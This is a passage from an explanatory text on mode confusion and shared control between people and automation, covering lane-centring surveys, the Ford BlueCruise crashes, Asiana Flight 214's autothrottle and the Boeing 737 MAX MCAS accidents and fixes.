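The survey's main weakness is that it covers only two brands for each design, and their buyers may differ in other ways. For the hazardous video, 48 percent of Tesla owners said they would steer to one side with the automation off, and 33 percent with it on. Nissan's system is cooperative, yet the share among its owners fell almost as much, from 54 to 41 percent. Only the share among Ford owners hardly changed, from 43 to 44 percent. The two questions offered slightly different options, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the effect on steering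 may have as much to do with Ford as with cooperative design. The answers are also intentions, which may not match what people do on the road.

Most owners in all four groups believed that their lane centring stayed on while they steered, though this was false for the Tesla and GM owners. Mueller and colleagues conclude that cooperative steering is the more intuitive design because it matches what people already expect. This is a good argument that doesn't depend on the comparison between brands. A Tesla or GM owner with the wrong belief may nudge the wheel, relax their grip and expect the car to keep steering.

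### Losing the steering while the speed stays on

The driver can lose steering support but keep automatic speed control, because the two usually come from separate systems working together. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Ford's BlueCruise combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control. Lane centring needs visible markings on both sides of the lane and has to stop if they disappear. Adaptive cruise control doesn't need the markings and can work by itself. The machine's share of the steering then falls from 1 to 0, while its share of the speed control stays at 1. This leaves the driver with the same tasks as someone using ordinary cruise control, though they may not have chosen it.

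In the Ford, a symbol on the instrument panel shows whether BlueCruise is in its hands-free mode or the mode that requires hands on the wheel. When the system switches out of hands-free mode, a visual alert can prompt the driver to hold the wheel. On one recorded trip this happened twice within about ten minutes, and the driver took the wheel within two seconds each time. But a driver watching the road may miss the symbol, and can't detect the switch from the car's speed if the speed stays steady.

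Many people also struggle to read the display. Before the IIHS survey, Mueller and colleagues showed people a picture of an instrument panel from their make of car and asked where they would look to see the set speed, whether the system had detected a vehicle ahead and whether it was helping to steer. Everyone who reached this test had said they used such a system, but about half failed. Some may have been pretending to use one to qualify for the survey, but a symbol on the panel is still a weak safeguard if many owners don't know where to find it.

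Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, observed this kind of mistake in a study where twelve people each drove a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on public roads and motorways in Warwickshire, England. All had used driver assistance before, and a safety driver sat beside them. The researchers coded the drivers' behaviour from video and counted five mode confusions, by four of the twelve drivers. In all five, the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off, which is more dangerous than the reverse because it can leave nobody steering.

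One driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would take an exit. They signalled and held their hands near the wheel, but a small push on the wheel had already switched Autopilot off. Nobody steered the car until the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it." Confusion also arose when a driver failed to switch Autopilot on properly or misread the display.

In this case, switching lane centring off when the driver steered caused mode confusion. Some people defend this design as a way to prevent such confusion, because a driver who steers then knows they are in charge. A cooperative system would have stayed on after the same small push, but a driver who wrongly believes that such a system is off may be surprised when the wheel moves.

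The drivers also let go of the wheel for long periods, despite warnings to hold it. Eleven of the twelve triggered a visual warning by keeping their hands off the wheel for 60 seconds. The warning appeared 20 times, and in seven cases the driver still hadn't responded 15 seconds later, when a tone sounded. One driver held the wheel only after 77 seconds, when the safety driver intervened.

Twelve drivers in one model of car can't show how common such mistakes are. The video came from a study of how drivers take back control. Researchers prompted the drivers to switch the automation on and off, so the drivers had more chances to get confused than on an ordinary trip. Still, they were alert and knew that cameras were filming them.

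Banks and colleagues conclude that the driver should keep either the steering or the speed, or else have no role in driving at all. This favors giving one of the two to the driver and the other to the system, but no group in their study drove that way. Some drivers in de Winter's simulator kept the steering and still hit the car in front, which is a reason for caution about dividing control this way.

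### The BlueCruise crashes

In early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary cars on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB published its findings on both crashes on 31 March 2026. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact in either crash.

The San Antonio driver was travelling at about 75 mph at night, following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total, and mostly looked at the central screen. At that speed a car covers about 167 m in five seconds, and hard braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it in 70 m. The driver-monitoring camera classified him as attentive. It raised an alarm only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

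The car didn't brake because its cruise control was designed to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph. Ford made this choice to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges that the sensors mistake for cars. Automatic emergency braking was still on, but in those conditions its radar and camera couldn't provide enough certainty to trigger it. So above 65 mph, the driver in practice had to notice stopped cars himself. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it didn't mention this limit. The driver could steer and brake, but he lacked information he needed to use that control.

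The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by a phone, and doing 72 mph in a 45 mph roadworks zone. The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash and linked it to overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio it also blamed the car's inability to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle, and in Philadelphia it blamed Ford's failure to tie the automation to its speed-limiting system.

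In both cases the driver of a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the same obstacle moments earlier. One changed lanes safely, while the other missed the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford drivers could have steered too, but being able to steer did not keep them involved. BlueCruise is a cooperative system, and even in hands-free mode the driver can steer without turning it off, as long as the car stays in its lane. But it calls for a hand on the wheel only when the driver switches hands-free mode on. With nobody touching the wheel, T_h is zero and the motor does all the steering, just as in a car that had taken over the whole task.

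Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" in BlueCruise, according to ArcaMax. Newsday reported that the criminal case against the Philadelphia driver was still pending at the end of March 2026, with no trial date. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for car safety, was conducting its own investigation of BlueCruise that month, according to Carrier Management (2026).

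The NTSB asked Ford to make the monitoring camera add up short glances away from the road and recognise when a driver is looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit while using it. These changes would improve how the car monitors the driver and what it does when the driver fails, but they would not give the driver more of the driving to do. The NTSB separately asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include "promotion of driver engagement by design". A rule that drivers must regularly steer to keep the system on would fit that description. Mueller and colleagues suggest something similar, but they point out that most of these systems are for straight roads, where there is little steering to share.

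## Asiana Flight 214: manual pitch, automatic thrust

Unlike the drivers in the BlueCruise crashes, who had stopped steering, the pilot of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was flying by hand when his Boeing 777 hit a seawall at San Francisco airport on 6 July 2013. He was controlling the pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and thought the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, was controlling the airspeed. It had stopped doing so while the aircraft was still more than 1,300 ft up, and nobody had taken over the task. Three of the 307 people on board died and 49 were seriously injured, according to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*.

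### The approach

*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) recounts the flight from the official investigation. The pilot was a captain with 9,684 flight hours, but he was still training on the 777 and had flown it for only 33.5 hours outside the simulator. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down the 3-degree glidepath to the runway was out of service. Air traffic control told the pilots to maintain 180 knots (333 km/h) until they were 5 nautical miles out. They descended too slowly and began the final approach 450 ft too high.

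1. At about 1,600 ft, the pilot selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, expecting it to cut the thrust and bring the aircraft down faster. But he had already set the target altitude to 3,000 ft, ready for a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). The autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle added power to climb.
2. He switched the autopilot off, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are.
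3. He set a target speed of 137 knots (254 km/h) and expected the autothrottle to keep to it. The aircraft was soon descending at 1,800 ft a minute, and a third pilot, sitting behind them, called out "sink rate" three times.
4. At 500 ft, where Asiana required a stable approach, the speed was exactly 137 knots and the aircraft was only slightly high. But it was descending at 1,200 ft a minute instead of about 700, and the engines were turning at 24 percent of their rated speed instead of 56. The crew should have gone around, but they continued.
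5. At 219 ft and about 130 knots, the lights beside the runway showed that they were well below the glidepath. The instructor said, "It's low." The pilot pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further.
6. At 90 ft and 110 knots, by the figures in the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the instructor called "speed" and pushed the levers forward. The speed fell to 103 knots before the engines could build up enough power, and about three seconds later the tail hit the seawall.

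At the 500 ft check, the airspeed was correct only because it happened to be passing through 137 knots as it fell. The engine reading would have revealed the problem, but a pilot who thinks a machine is controlling the thrust has little reason to look at it. Continuing the approach was also normal, since crews go on to land after about 97 percent of unstable approaches.

Pitch and thrust are so closely coupled that the pilot couldn't have saved the approach with pitch alone. Any thrust left over after overcoming drag makes an aircraft climb or speed up, and any shortfall makes it descend or slow down:

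(thrust − drag) / weight = slope of the path + (rate of change of speed) / g

Between 500 ft and the stall warning at 39 ft, the aircraft flew about 1,760 m, lost 140 m of height and slowed from 137 to 103 knots. That loss of speed is equivalent in energy to another 110 m of height. Ignoring wind and the late burst of power, the left side of the equation was therefore about −250 / 1,760, or −0.14. A 3-degree glidepath has a slope of −0.05, so an aircraft staying on it would lose about 1.7 knots every second to account for the remaining −0.09. To hold 137 knots with the engines idling, the pilot would have had to descend at about 8 degrees. He needed thrust to hold both the glidepath and the speed.

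### Why nobody noticed

The duty of holding the speed moved twice within a few seconds.

| | Pitch | Thrust | What held the airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before flight level change | Autopilot, to keep a set rate of descent | Autothrottle, to keep the set speed | Autothrottle |
| Flight level change selected | Autopilot, to keep the set speed | Autothrottle, to climb to 3,000 ft | Autopilot |
| Autopilot off, levers at idle | Pilot | Stays at idle (HOLD) | Nothing |

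In flight level change mode, the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. The pilot switched off the autopilot to stop an unwanted climb, which also switched off the only system that was holding the speed. He thought the automation was controlling the thrust, but he was controlling it himself, and his last command had set it to idle. If we write the automation's share of pitch first and its share of thrust second, he thought the allocation was (0, 1) when it was (0, 0).

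According to HindSight (2014), an air safety magazine, the notice of this change was the word HOLD, in green, on a display in front of each pilot. Asiana's procedures required the pilot to call out his selection of flight level change, but he had not done so, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps at the time. The thrust levers stayed still, and nothing pushed against the pilot's hands as a system did in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

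The pilot also thought the autothrottle would protect him if the plane flew too slowly. If the speed gets too low while a 777's autothrottle is switched off, it can turn itself on and add power, and his simulator training had included a demonstration of this. But it does not do this if it is connected and in HOLD, a paradox that Informa Markets points out. The pilot would therefore have had better protection with the autothrottle off. He told investigators he was "astonished" that it had not kept up the speed, FlightGlobal reports.

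Each pilot has a flight director, which shows guidance on how to fly. When both flight directors are off at the same time and the autopilot is also off, the autothrottle resets to its speed mode. Boeing's manuals for the crew didn't mention this reset. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off and then turning the instructor's back on. The crew loosely followed it on this flight, but the two were never off at the same moment. If they had been, the crew would have accidentally restored automatic speed control, and the autothrottle would have held 137 knots, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

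*Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports a talk by two of the investigators, William Bramble and Roger Cox. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the pilot took at least 24. Bramble attributed this mainly to their belief that the autothrottle was controlling the speed, since people look less at what they expect a machine to handle, especially when they are busy. Fatigue contributed, as did the pilot's failure to trim the aircraft (adjust it so that it would fly level without pressure on the controls). He was already pulling back with 15 or 20 lb of force at the normal approach speed, so he was less likely to feel the extra pull as the speed dropped.

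Keeping part of the task therefore kept the pilot busy but didn't give him the information he needed. Under Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, he had causal power, since he could have pushed the levers forward at any time, but he lacked epistemic access, because he didn't know that he needed to. Flying by hand also took his attention away from the speed, much as steering may have distracted the drivers in de Winter's simulator who hit the car in front.

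### Crew error and design

In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the crew for mismanaging the descent, unintentionally switching off automatic speed control, monitoring airspeed poorly and starting the go-around too late. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. They also included poor communication, poor supervision, fatigue and the pilot's lack of training in visual approaches.

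John Cashman, Boeing's chief pilot on the 777 programme, told a hearing in December 2013 that the autothrottle was there to help crews, not replace them, and that the crew was "ultimately responsible", according to Claims Journal (2014). Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to keep up the speed, but argued that inconsistent automation had contributed to the crash by disabling the minimum-speed protection. It also complained that the low-speed alert came too late for a recovery and asked for an audible alert, AIN (2014) reports.

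Both were partly right. The approach was already going wrong before the autothrottle went into HOLD. Boeing's test pilots tried to correct it in a simulator from the start of the final approach, and could not get it stable by 500 ft without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate. A crew that had gone around at 500 ft would have been safe whatever the autothrottle was doing. But other Asiana pilots and instructors had misunderstood HOLD in similar ways to the pilot, and NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt said that other 777 and 787 pilots had run into the same behaviour. Lowy and Mendoza (2014) reported for the Associated Press that US and European regulators had raised the feature with Boeing before the accident.

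An Asiana ground instructor called the behaviour of HOLD an "anomaly" and told investigators that he had warned his students, including this pilot, about it. If that is right, the pilot had heard the fact he needed and didn't use it, which weakens the case for better training as the main remedy.

### What mode confusion is

Mode confusion can mean being wrong about which mode the machine is in. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) also uses the term when a crew does not understand what the machine does in a certain mode. The two problems often occur together. The Asiana pilot missed the change to HOLD partly because he didn't know that his own actions could cause it.

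How the mode changes also matters. A direct mode change happens when a person commands it, for example by pressing a button. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues define an indirect mode change, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, as one that the automation makes without an explicit command. Their example is a flight management system loosely based on that of the MD-11 airliner. If the aircraft gets too fast during a descent, near a height where a speed limit applies, the system levels it off. The main mode display stays the same, and the pilots see only a message elsewhere about the speed limit.

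HOLD lies between the two. The pilot did act, but he asked for idle thrust and got a new mode as a side effect. Nancy Leveson, a co-author of that paper, had earlier identified six features of a design that can cause mode confusion:

- ambiguous interfaces
- inconsistent behaviour
- indirect mode changes
- limits on the operator's authority
- unintended side effects
- lack of appropriate feedback

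At least three of these fit the 777. The change to HOLD was a side effect, the feedback was one green word, and the low-speed protection behaved inconsistently.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain why indirect changes are troublesome. Early automation changed modes only when the operator did something, so operators could keep track of the mode by remembering what they had done. Later systems also change mode when the aircraft reaches a target or approaches a safety limit, so pilots have to predict the machine's behaviour and can make a dangerous mistake by doing nothing.

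Their example is an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, which was normally harmless. But the aircraft was probably within 200 ft of its previous target altitude, and in that range selecting a lower one also triggered open descent, a mode that holds the engines at idle. The aircraft could enter that mode in at least three ways, and the crew realised what had happened only ten seconds before impact. As in San Francisco, the engines were idling and the pilots were slow to find out why.

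Pilots often experience milder versions of this problem. Joshi and colleagues cite a survey of 1,268 pilots, published in Australia in 1999, in which 73 percent said they had accidentally selected a wrong mode and 61 percent said the automation still sometimes surprised them.

### Asking pilots who is in charge

Sarter and Woods tested this with 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown that model on regular services, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor as the other pilot. The researchers built in tasks and failures meant to expose gaps in the pilots' understanding, and asked them questions during quiet parts of the flight. An observer recorded the pilots' answers and actions.

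Just before take-off, each pilot was asked how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the autothrottle pushes the levers to take-off thrust until the speed reaches 64 knots. A pilot who pulls them back before then has to disconnect the autothrottle, or the levers will move forward again. Above 64 knots, the autothrottle enters its own hold mode and the pilot can move the levers freely.

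| Question | Pilots who answered correctly (of 20) |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon a take-off at 40 knots? | 4 |
| Which two thrust modes will the display show during take-off? | 5 |
| At what height does the go-around mode become available? | 5 |
| What are the three ways to leave the approach mode once it has locked on? | 3 |

Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection in the first question. Of the four who included it, one thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know why it mattered. The 16 would have taken over the thrust without realising that the machine was still controlling it. The Asiana pilot made the opposite mistake, having control of the thrust but thinking the machine had it.

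Some pilots could describe the autothrottle's modes correctly afterwards but had failed to apply that knowledge during the abandoned take-off. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, and the Asiana pilot may have had the same problem if his instructor did warn him. In another test, the simulator dropped the glidepath signal during the approach. Its indicator disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, yet some took several minutes to notice. People are bad at noticing when something disappears, which is also a reason to doubt that motionless thrust levers would alert anyone.

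Most of the pilots handled routine tasks well, and experience made a clear difference in only three tasks. Some were surprised by gaps in their own knowledge, and one said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The results can't show how often such mistakes happen in service, because the researchers chose situations that were likely to cause trouble. The pilots were volunteers, and in the take-off test they only described what they would do. A pilot whose levers started creeping forward might well hold them back, as two of the pilots said they would. But the study shows that trained pilots can fly normally for a long time without a correct idea of whether they or the automation controls the thrust.

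### Finding the trap before anyone flies

Designers can search for some of these traps without a simulator. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes the machine as a small state diagram showing its modes and the events that switch between them. He then draws a second, simpler diagram of the pilot's mental model. A program runs both diagrams through every sequence of events and stops when they differ in an important way.

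Rushby's example comes from a study in which airline crews flew simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88. One captain set a target altitude of 5,000 ft, which armed a function that would stop the climb there. As the aircraft neared 5,000 ft, it automatically switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off and left nothing to stop the aircraft at 5,000 ft. It reached about 5,500 ft before levelling off.

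In Rushby's pilot diagram, the function stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot disarms it. The two diagrams agree as long as this holds:

pilot expects the climb to stop = (function is armed) or (aircraft is levelling off)

The program took 0.24 seconds to find the failure, which occurs when the pilot arms the function, gets close to the altitude and then chooses a new rate of climb. Rushby then tried a repair that Leveson and a colleague had proposed after checking the design by hand. The program found that it created a different surprise. He corrected that, found another, and had to make one more change before the two diagrams agreed in every case. His model was simplified, and he didn't know how closely it matched the real autopilot. Still, his attempts show how easily a repair to one transition can cause a problem in another.

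The same comparison works for HOLD. The pilot's diagram hardly needs more than one state, because he thought the autothrottle was "always working". The comparison checks whether some system is actually holding the speed when the pilot believes one is.

| Event | In the aircraft | In the pilot's mental model | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, in vertical speed mode | Autothrottle holds the speed | Autothrottle holds the speed | Yes |
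| Select flight level change | Autopilot holds the speed | Autothrottle holds the speed | Yes |
| Autopilot off, levers to idle | HOLD: nothing holds the speed | Autothrottle goes back to holding the speed | **No** |
| Speed gets too low | HOLD: no response | Autothrottle wakes up and adds power | **No** |
| Both flight directors off (not done) | Autothrottle holds the speed | Autothrottle holds the speed | Yes |

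The diagrams diverge in the third row. In the second row they show the same result, but the pilot was already wrong about which system was producing it. That error did no harm until he switched off the autopilot.

In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann also account for what the person can see. The person's model needs to change to match each visible event, but when an event is invisible, the machine moves to a new state and the person's model stays the same. The switch to HOLD was visible in principle, but for this crew it worked like an invisible event. Their method looks for combinations of states that are unsafe for the task, such as, in this case, an aircraft in HOLD with a pilot who expects it to maintain its speed.

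Designers could close the gap by having the autothrottle resume holding the speed after the pilot moves the levers. But a pilot who wanted idle thrust would then find the levers moving forward again, which is the trap in the 737 at 40 knots. Alternatively, designers could have the autothrottle leave HOLD when the speed gets too low. The pilot would still be wrong about the mode, but the mistake would be less likely to kill anyone. This second change seems better because it leaves the pilot's command alone until the aircraft is in danger. As Rushby's example shows, designers would still need to run the comparison again after making the change.

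The method depends on guessing what pilots believe. If an engineer had assumed that pilots knew about HOLD, the comparison would have shown no problem. Rushby suggests taking the mental model from training materials, which would probably have worked here because the slides used to train 777 pilots left out the exception. He also acknowledges that his method does not account for the demands on a pilot's attention or the difficulty of recalling the right model. It would therefore miss the case of a pilot who knows the exception but forgets it at 1,500 ft on approach.

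A computer search can also find mode changes that experts missed. Joshi and colleagues studied a flight guidance system with a default mode that pilots never select directly. They started with 19 known ways of entering it, and their search found two more. Byrnes and Sturton (2019) later applied the idea to cars in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, and found 52 transitions in which the interface could leave the driver unsure of the system's state.

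### After the accident

The NTSB made 27 recommendations, 15 of them to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the US. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing improve its training on the autothrottle and demonstrate when the low-speed protection does not work. It also asked for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, and for standards for a low-energy alert that accounts for height and engine response as well as speed. The 777's existing alert was designed for cruising flight, where a crew has more height to recover. According to AOPA's *'The human must be the boss'*, the board's members did not seem to fully agree on how far the remedies should go.

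The NTSB can only recommend changes, and the clearest changes after the crash were in training. Asiana added straight-in visual approaches to its syllabus. The FAA had already advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and a new rule made training in manual flying compulsory at US airlines. This practice should help pilots notice a falling speed, and the NTSB thought it would probably have helped the pilot flying Flight 214. The requests for a design review and a new alert were more important, because training does not change what a 777's autothrottle does in HOLD.

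## The Boeing 737 MAX: two controls acting on the same motion

The crews of the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019 knew they had to act, unlike the pilot of Asiana 214. The nose was dropping and they pulled back to raise it, but software was pushing it down with a more powerful control. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

### The elevator and the stabiliser

The tail of a 737 has a small horizontal wing, the stabiliser, with hinged surfaces called elevators along its rear edge. Pilots move the elevators with the control column. The whole stabiliser also pivots through about 17 degrees, and pilots normally use it to trim the aircraft, either with switches that run an electric motor or with a hand wheel. Both surfaces change the aircraft's pitch, so they are very strongly coupled.

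The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. When the wing meets the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack), the engines make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the stabiliser nose-down so that the pilot has to pull harder. Airliners rarely fly at such angles (FAA, 2020), so most pilots would never have noticed MCAS.

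The FAA's review and KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, explain how the original version worked:

1. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It ran on one of two flight computers, which read only the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side of the aircraft.
2. If the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second. One command could move it up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took about nine seconds, but only 0.65 degrees at high speed.
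3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their electric trim switches. This also reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high five seconds later, it acted again.
4. Each command started from wherever the stabiliser already was, so several could add up.

Pulling the column did not stop MCAS, although it stopped other automatic trim. All 737s have switches that stop the stabiliser moving against the column. But MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled the switch that would have stopped it. Disabling it made sense when the angle of attack really was high, but when the reading was false, it removed a protection that pilots had on other 737s.

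Boeing first designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in March 2016 to improve handling near a stall. In Boeing's simulator tests, pilots could counter an unwanted movement with the column alone. But Boeing did not simulate the false warnings that a faulty sensor would also cause, and neither of the two hazards that KNKT describes involved repeated MCAS activations. Boeing assumed that pilots would immediately use trim to remove any unwanted force.

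### Lion Air 610: twenty-six activations

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 21 degrees higher than its right. The captain's control column shook, falsely warning of a stall, and messages warned that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, automatic trim moved the stabiliser 2.3 degrees nose-down in about ten seconds. They extended the flaps again, then retracted them about three minutes later. MCAS activated at least 26 times in the remaining six and a half minutes of the flight.

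The captain was flying for the first 21 activations. He countered them with the trim switches, mostly for three to seven seconds at a time, and kept the stabiliser close to where he needed it, but his switches moved it more slowly than MCAS did. In one case that KNKT recorded, eight seconds of trimming moved the stabiliser back by 1.6 degrees, or 0.2 degrees a second. At that rate, he had to trim for about four seconds to undo three seconds of MCAS, and each time he trimmed he also reset MCAS. The aircraft's manuals did not mention the system. While he was trimming, the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read it aloud, and air traffic controllers gave the crew new headings.

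The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The flight recorder stopped one minute after the first officer said, "I have control."

| Seconds after he took control | MCAS trimmed nose-down for | First officer then trimmed nose-up for | Lowest stabiliser position (0 = fully nose-down) | His pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4° | – |
| 21 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 2.9° | 65 lb |
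| 33 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3° | 82 lb |
| 49 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3° | 93 lb |
| 59 | Until the recording ended | – | – | – |

The stabiliser was at 5.4 degrees just before the first of these activations. The certification rules that KNKT quotes allow a column force of up to 75 lb (34 kg) for a short pull with both hands, and 10 lb for a long one. By the third activation the first officer was exceeding both limits. He still had the trim switches that had worked for the captain, but he used them too briefly.

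A simple sum describes how the crew lost control. Let d be the stabiliser's distance from the position in which the aircraft would fly level without any force on the column. After n activations,

d = (m₁ − p₁) + (m₂ − p₂) + … + (mₙ − pₙ)

where each m is the movement MCAS adds and each p is the amount the pilot trims back. Let D be the largest d that the pilot can offset by pulling the column. The pilot controls the pitch only while d is smaller than D. The captain kept d small by trimming back almost everything MCAS added, but under the first officer it grew to about 5 degrees.

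D also shrinks as the aircraft speeds up, because a device that imitates the force of the air makes the column heavier. An aircraft pitching down gains speed, so an activation that the pilot doesn't trim away can increase d and reduce D at the same time. When investigators recreated the fault in a simulator, holding the column against one activation took significant force. After two full activations without trimming, one participant called the column "too heavy".

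### The cutout switches

The evening before, another crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor and landed safely. The captain compared the displays, decided his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain treated this as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which pilots already had a procedure, and used two cutout switches to cut the power to the trim motor. When he restored the power a few minutes later, the nose-down trim came back almost at once, so he cut the power again. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

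The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew who had never heard of MCAS could work out what was wrong and deal with it. One successful crew is weak evidence for that, especially because a third pilot in the cockpit warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. The captain didn't report the stall warning or his use of the cutout switches, so the next crew never received the most useful information he had.

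Each of the controls available to the pilots had a different weakness:

| Control | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Column | Moved the elevators | Didn't stop MCAS, and got heavier with speed |
| Electric trim switches | Stopped MCAS and moved the stabiliser back | Reset MCAS, which could act again after five seconds |
| Cutout switches | Stopped MCAS completely | Also disabled electric trim, and left the stabiliser where it was |
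| Hand wheel | Moved the stabiliser without the motor | Harder to turn at high speed |

The cutout switches therefore worked best early, before d became large. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 shows what could happen when a crew used them later. The aircraft took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and its left sensor soon read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarises, MCAS commanded nose-down trim four times, and the stabiliser moved three times. The crew countered with electric trim and then used the cutout switches, but found that manual trim did not work. They later restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

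### Design, maintenance, training and crew response

KNKT listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), KNKT saw Boeing as the catalyst but thought the accident would not have happened without the other factors.

One of these was maintenance. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, which a Lion Air engineer fitted in Denpasar the day before the crash. Investigators later installed a sensor with a known error of about 33 degrees on another MAX, and the prescribed installation test detected the error. The engineer had not recorded his test readings. He gave investigators photographs as evidence, but one dated from before the sensor arrived and others were of a different aircraft. Investigators could not establish whether he had done the test properly.

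A message saying that the two sensors disagreed could have helped the crew. Boeing had intended the message to be standard, but by mistake the software showed it only to airlines that bought an optional display. About 20 percent of airlines had bought it, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

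Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, told the Los Angeles Times that the report confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA's oversight had been inadequate (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

The investigators of the Ethiopian crash disagreed more openly. Ethiopia's final report blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB (2022) published its own comments after the Ethiopians left them out of the report. It argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The French BEA's summary, *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, lists inappropriate crew actions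 alongside the damaged sensor and MCAS.

The NTSB also disputed Ethiopia's finding about missing MCAS documentation, calling it misleading because Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash. But according to Aviation Week, regulators had only required airlines to pass on written instructions and had not required formal training for pilots.

Crew response mattered, since one of the three crews landed safely, but the design is not acceptable just because pilots could have recovered. One false sensor reading gave them several misleading warnings and a control that kept counteracting their inputs, and they had to find the right procedure before the column became too heavy. The FAA later required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure after a stabiliser failure.

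### Limiting what the software can do

The FAA approved three main changes to MCAS in November 2020.

In the first change, the software compares the two sensors and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The sensors differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so this change alone would probably have prevented both crashes. However, if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS continues with the other.

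Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack becomes high. Pilots can still interrupt it with their trim switches, but this no longer resets it. After an interruption, MCAS can finish the original command, up to 2.5 degrees in total, but it cannot start another until the angle has fallen well below the threshold.

The third change limits the stabiliser's total movement. The software compares the stabiliser's current position with its position when MCAS first activated, and turns MCAS off before the difference becomes too large for the pilots to hold the aircraft level with the column alone. In the notation above, it keeps d below D. The FAA does not expect the limit to take effect, because the other two changes should prevent repeated activations.

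This last change follows a general principle: when a person and a machine both control the same outcome, the machine must not be able to do more than the person can counter. The designer has to add up all the machine's commands and check the total in the conditions where the person's control is weakest. Boeing's original limit of 2.5 degrees did not meet this requirement because it applied to each command separately.

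The limit also helps a pilot who doesn't understand what is happening. Pulling the column still doesn't stop MCAS in the new design, but it is enough to keep the aircraft level, so even a pilot who has never heard of MCAS can still control the pitch.

### The same contest at Nagoya

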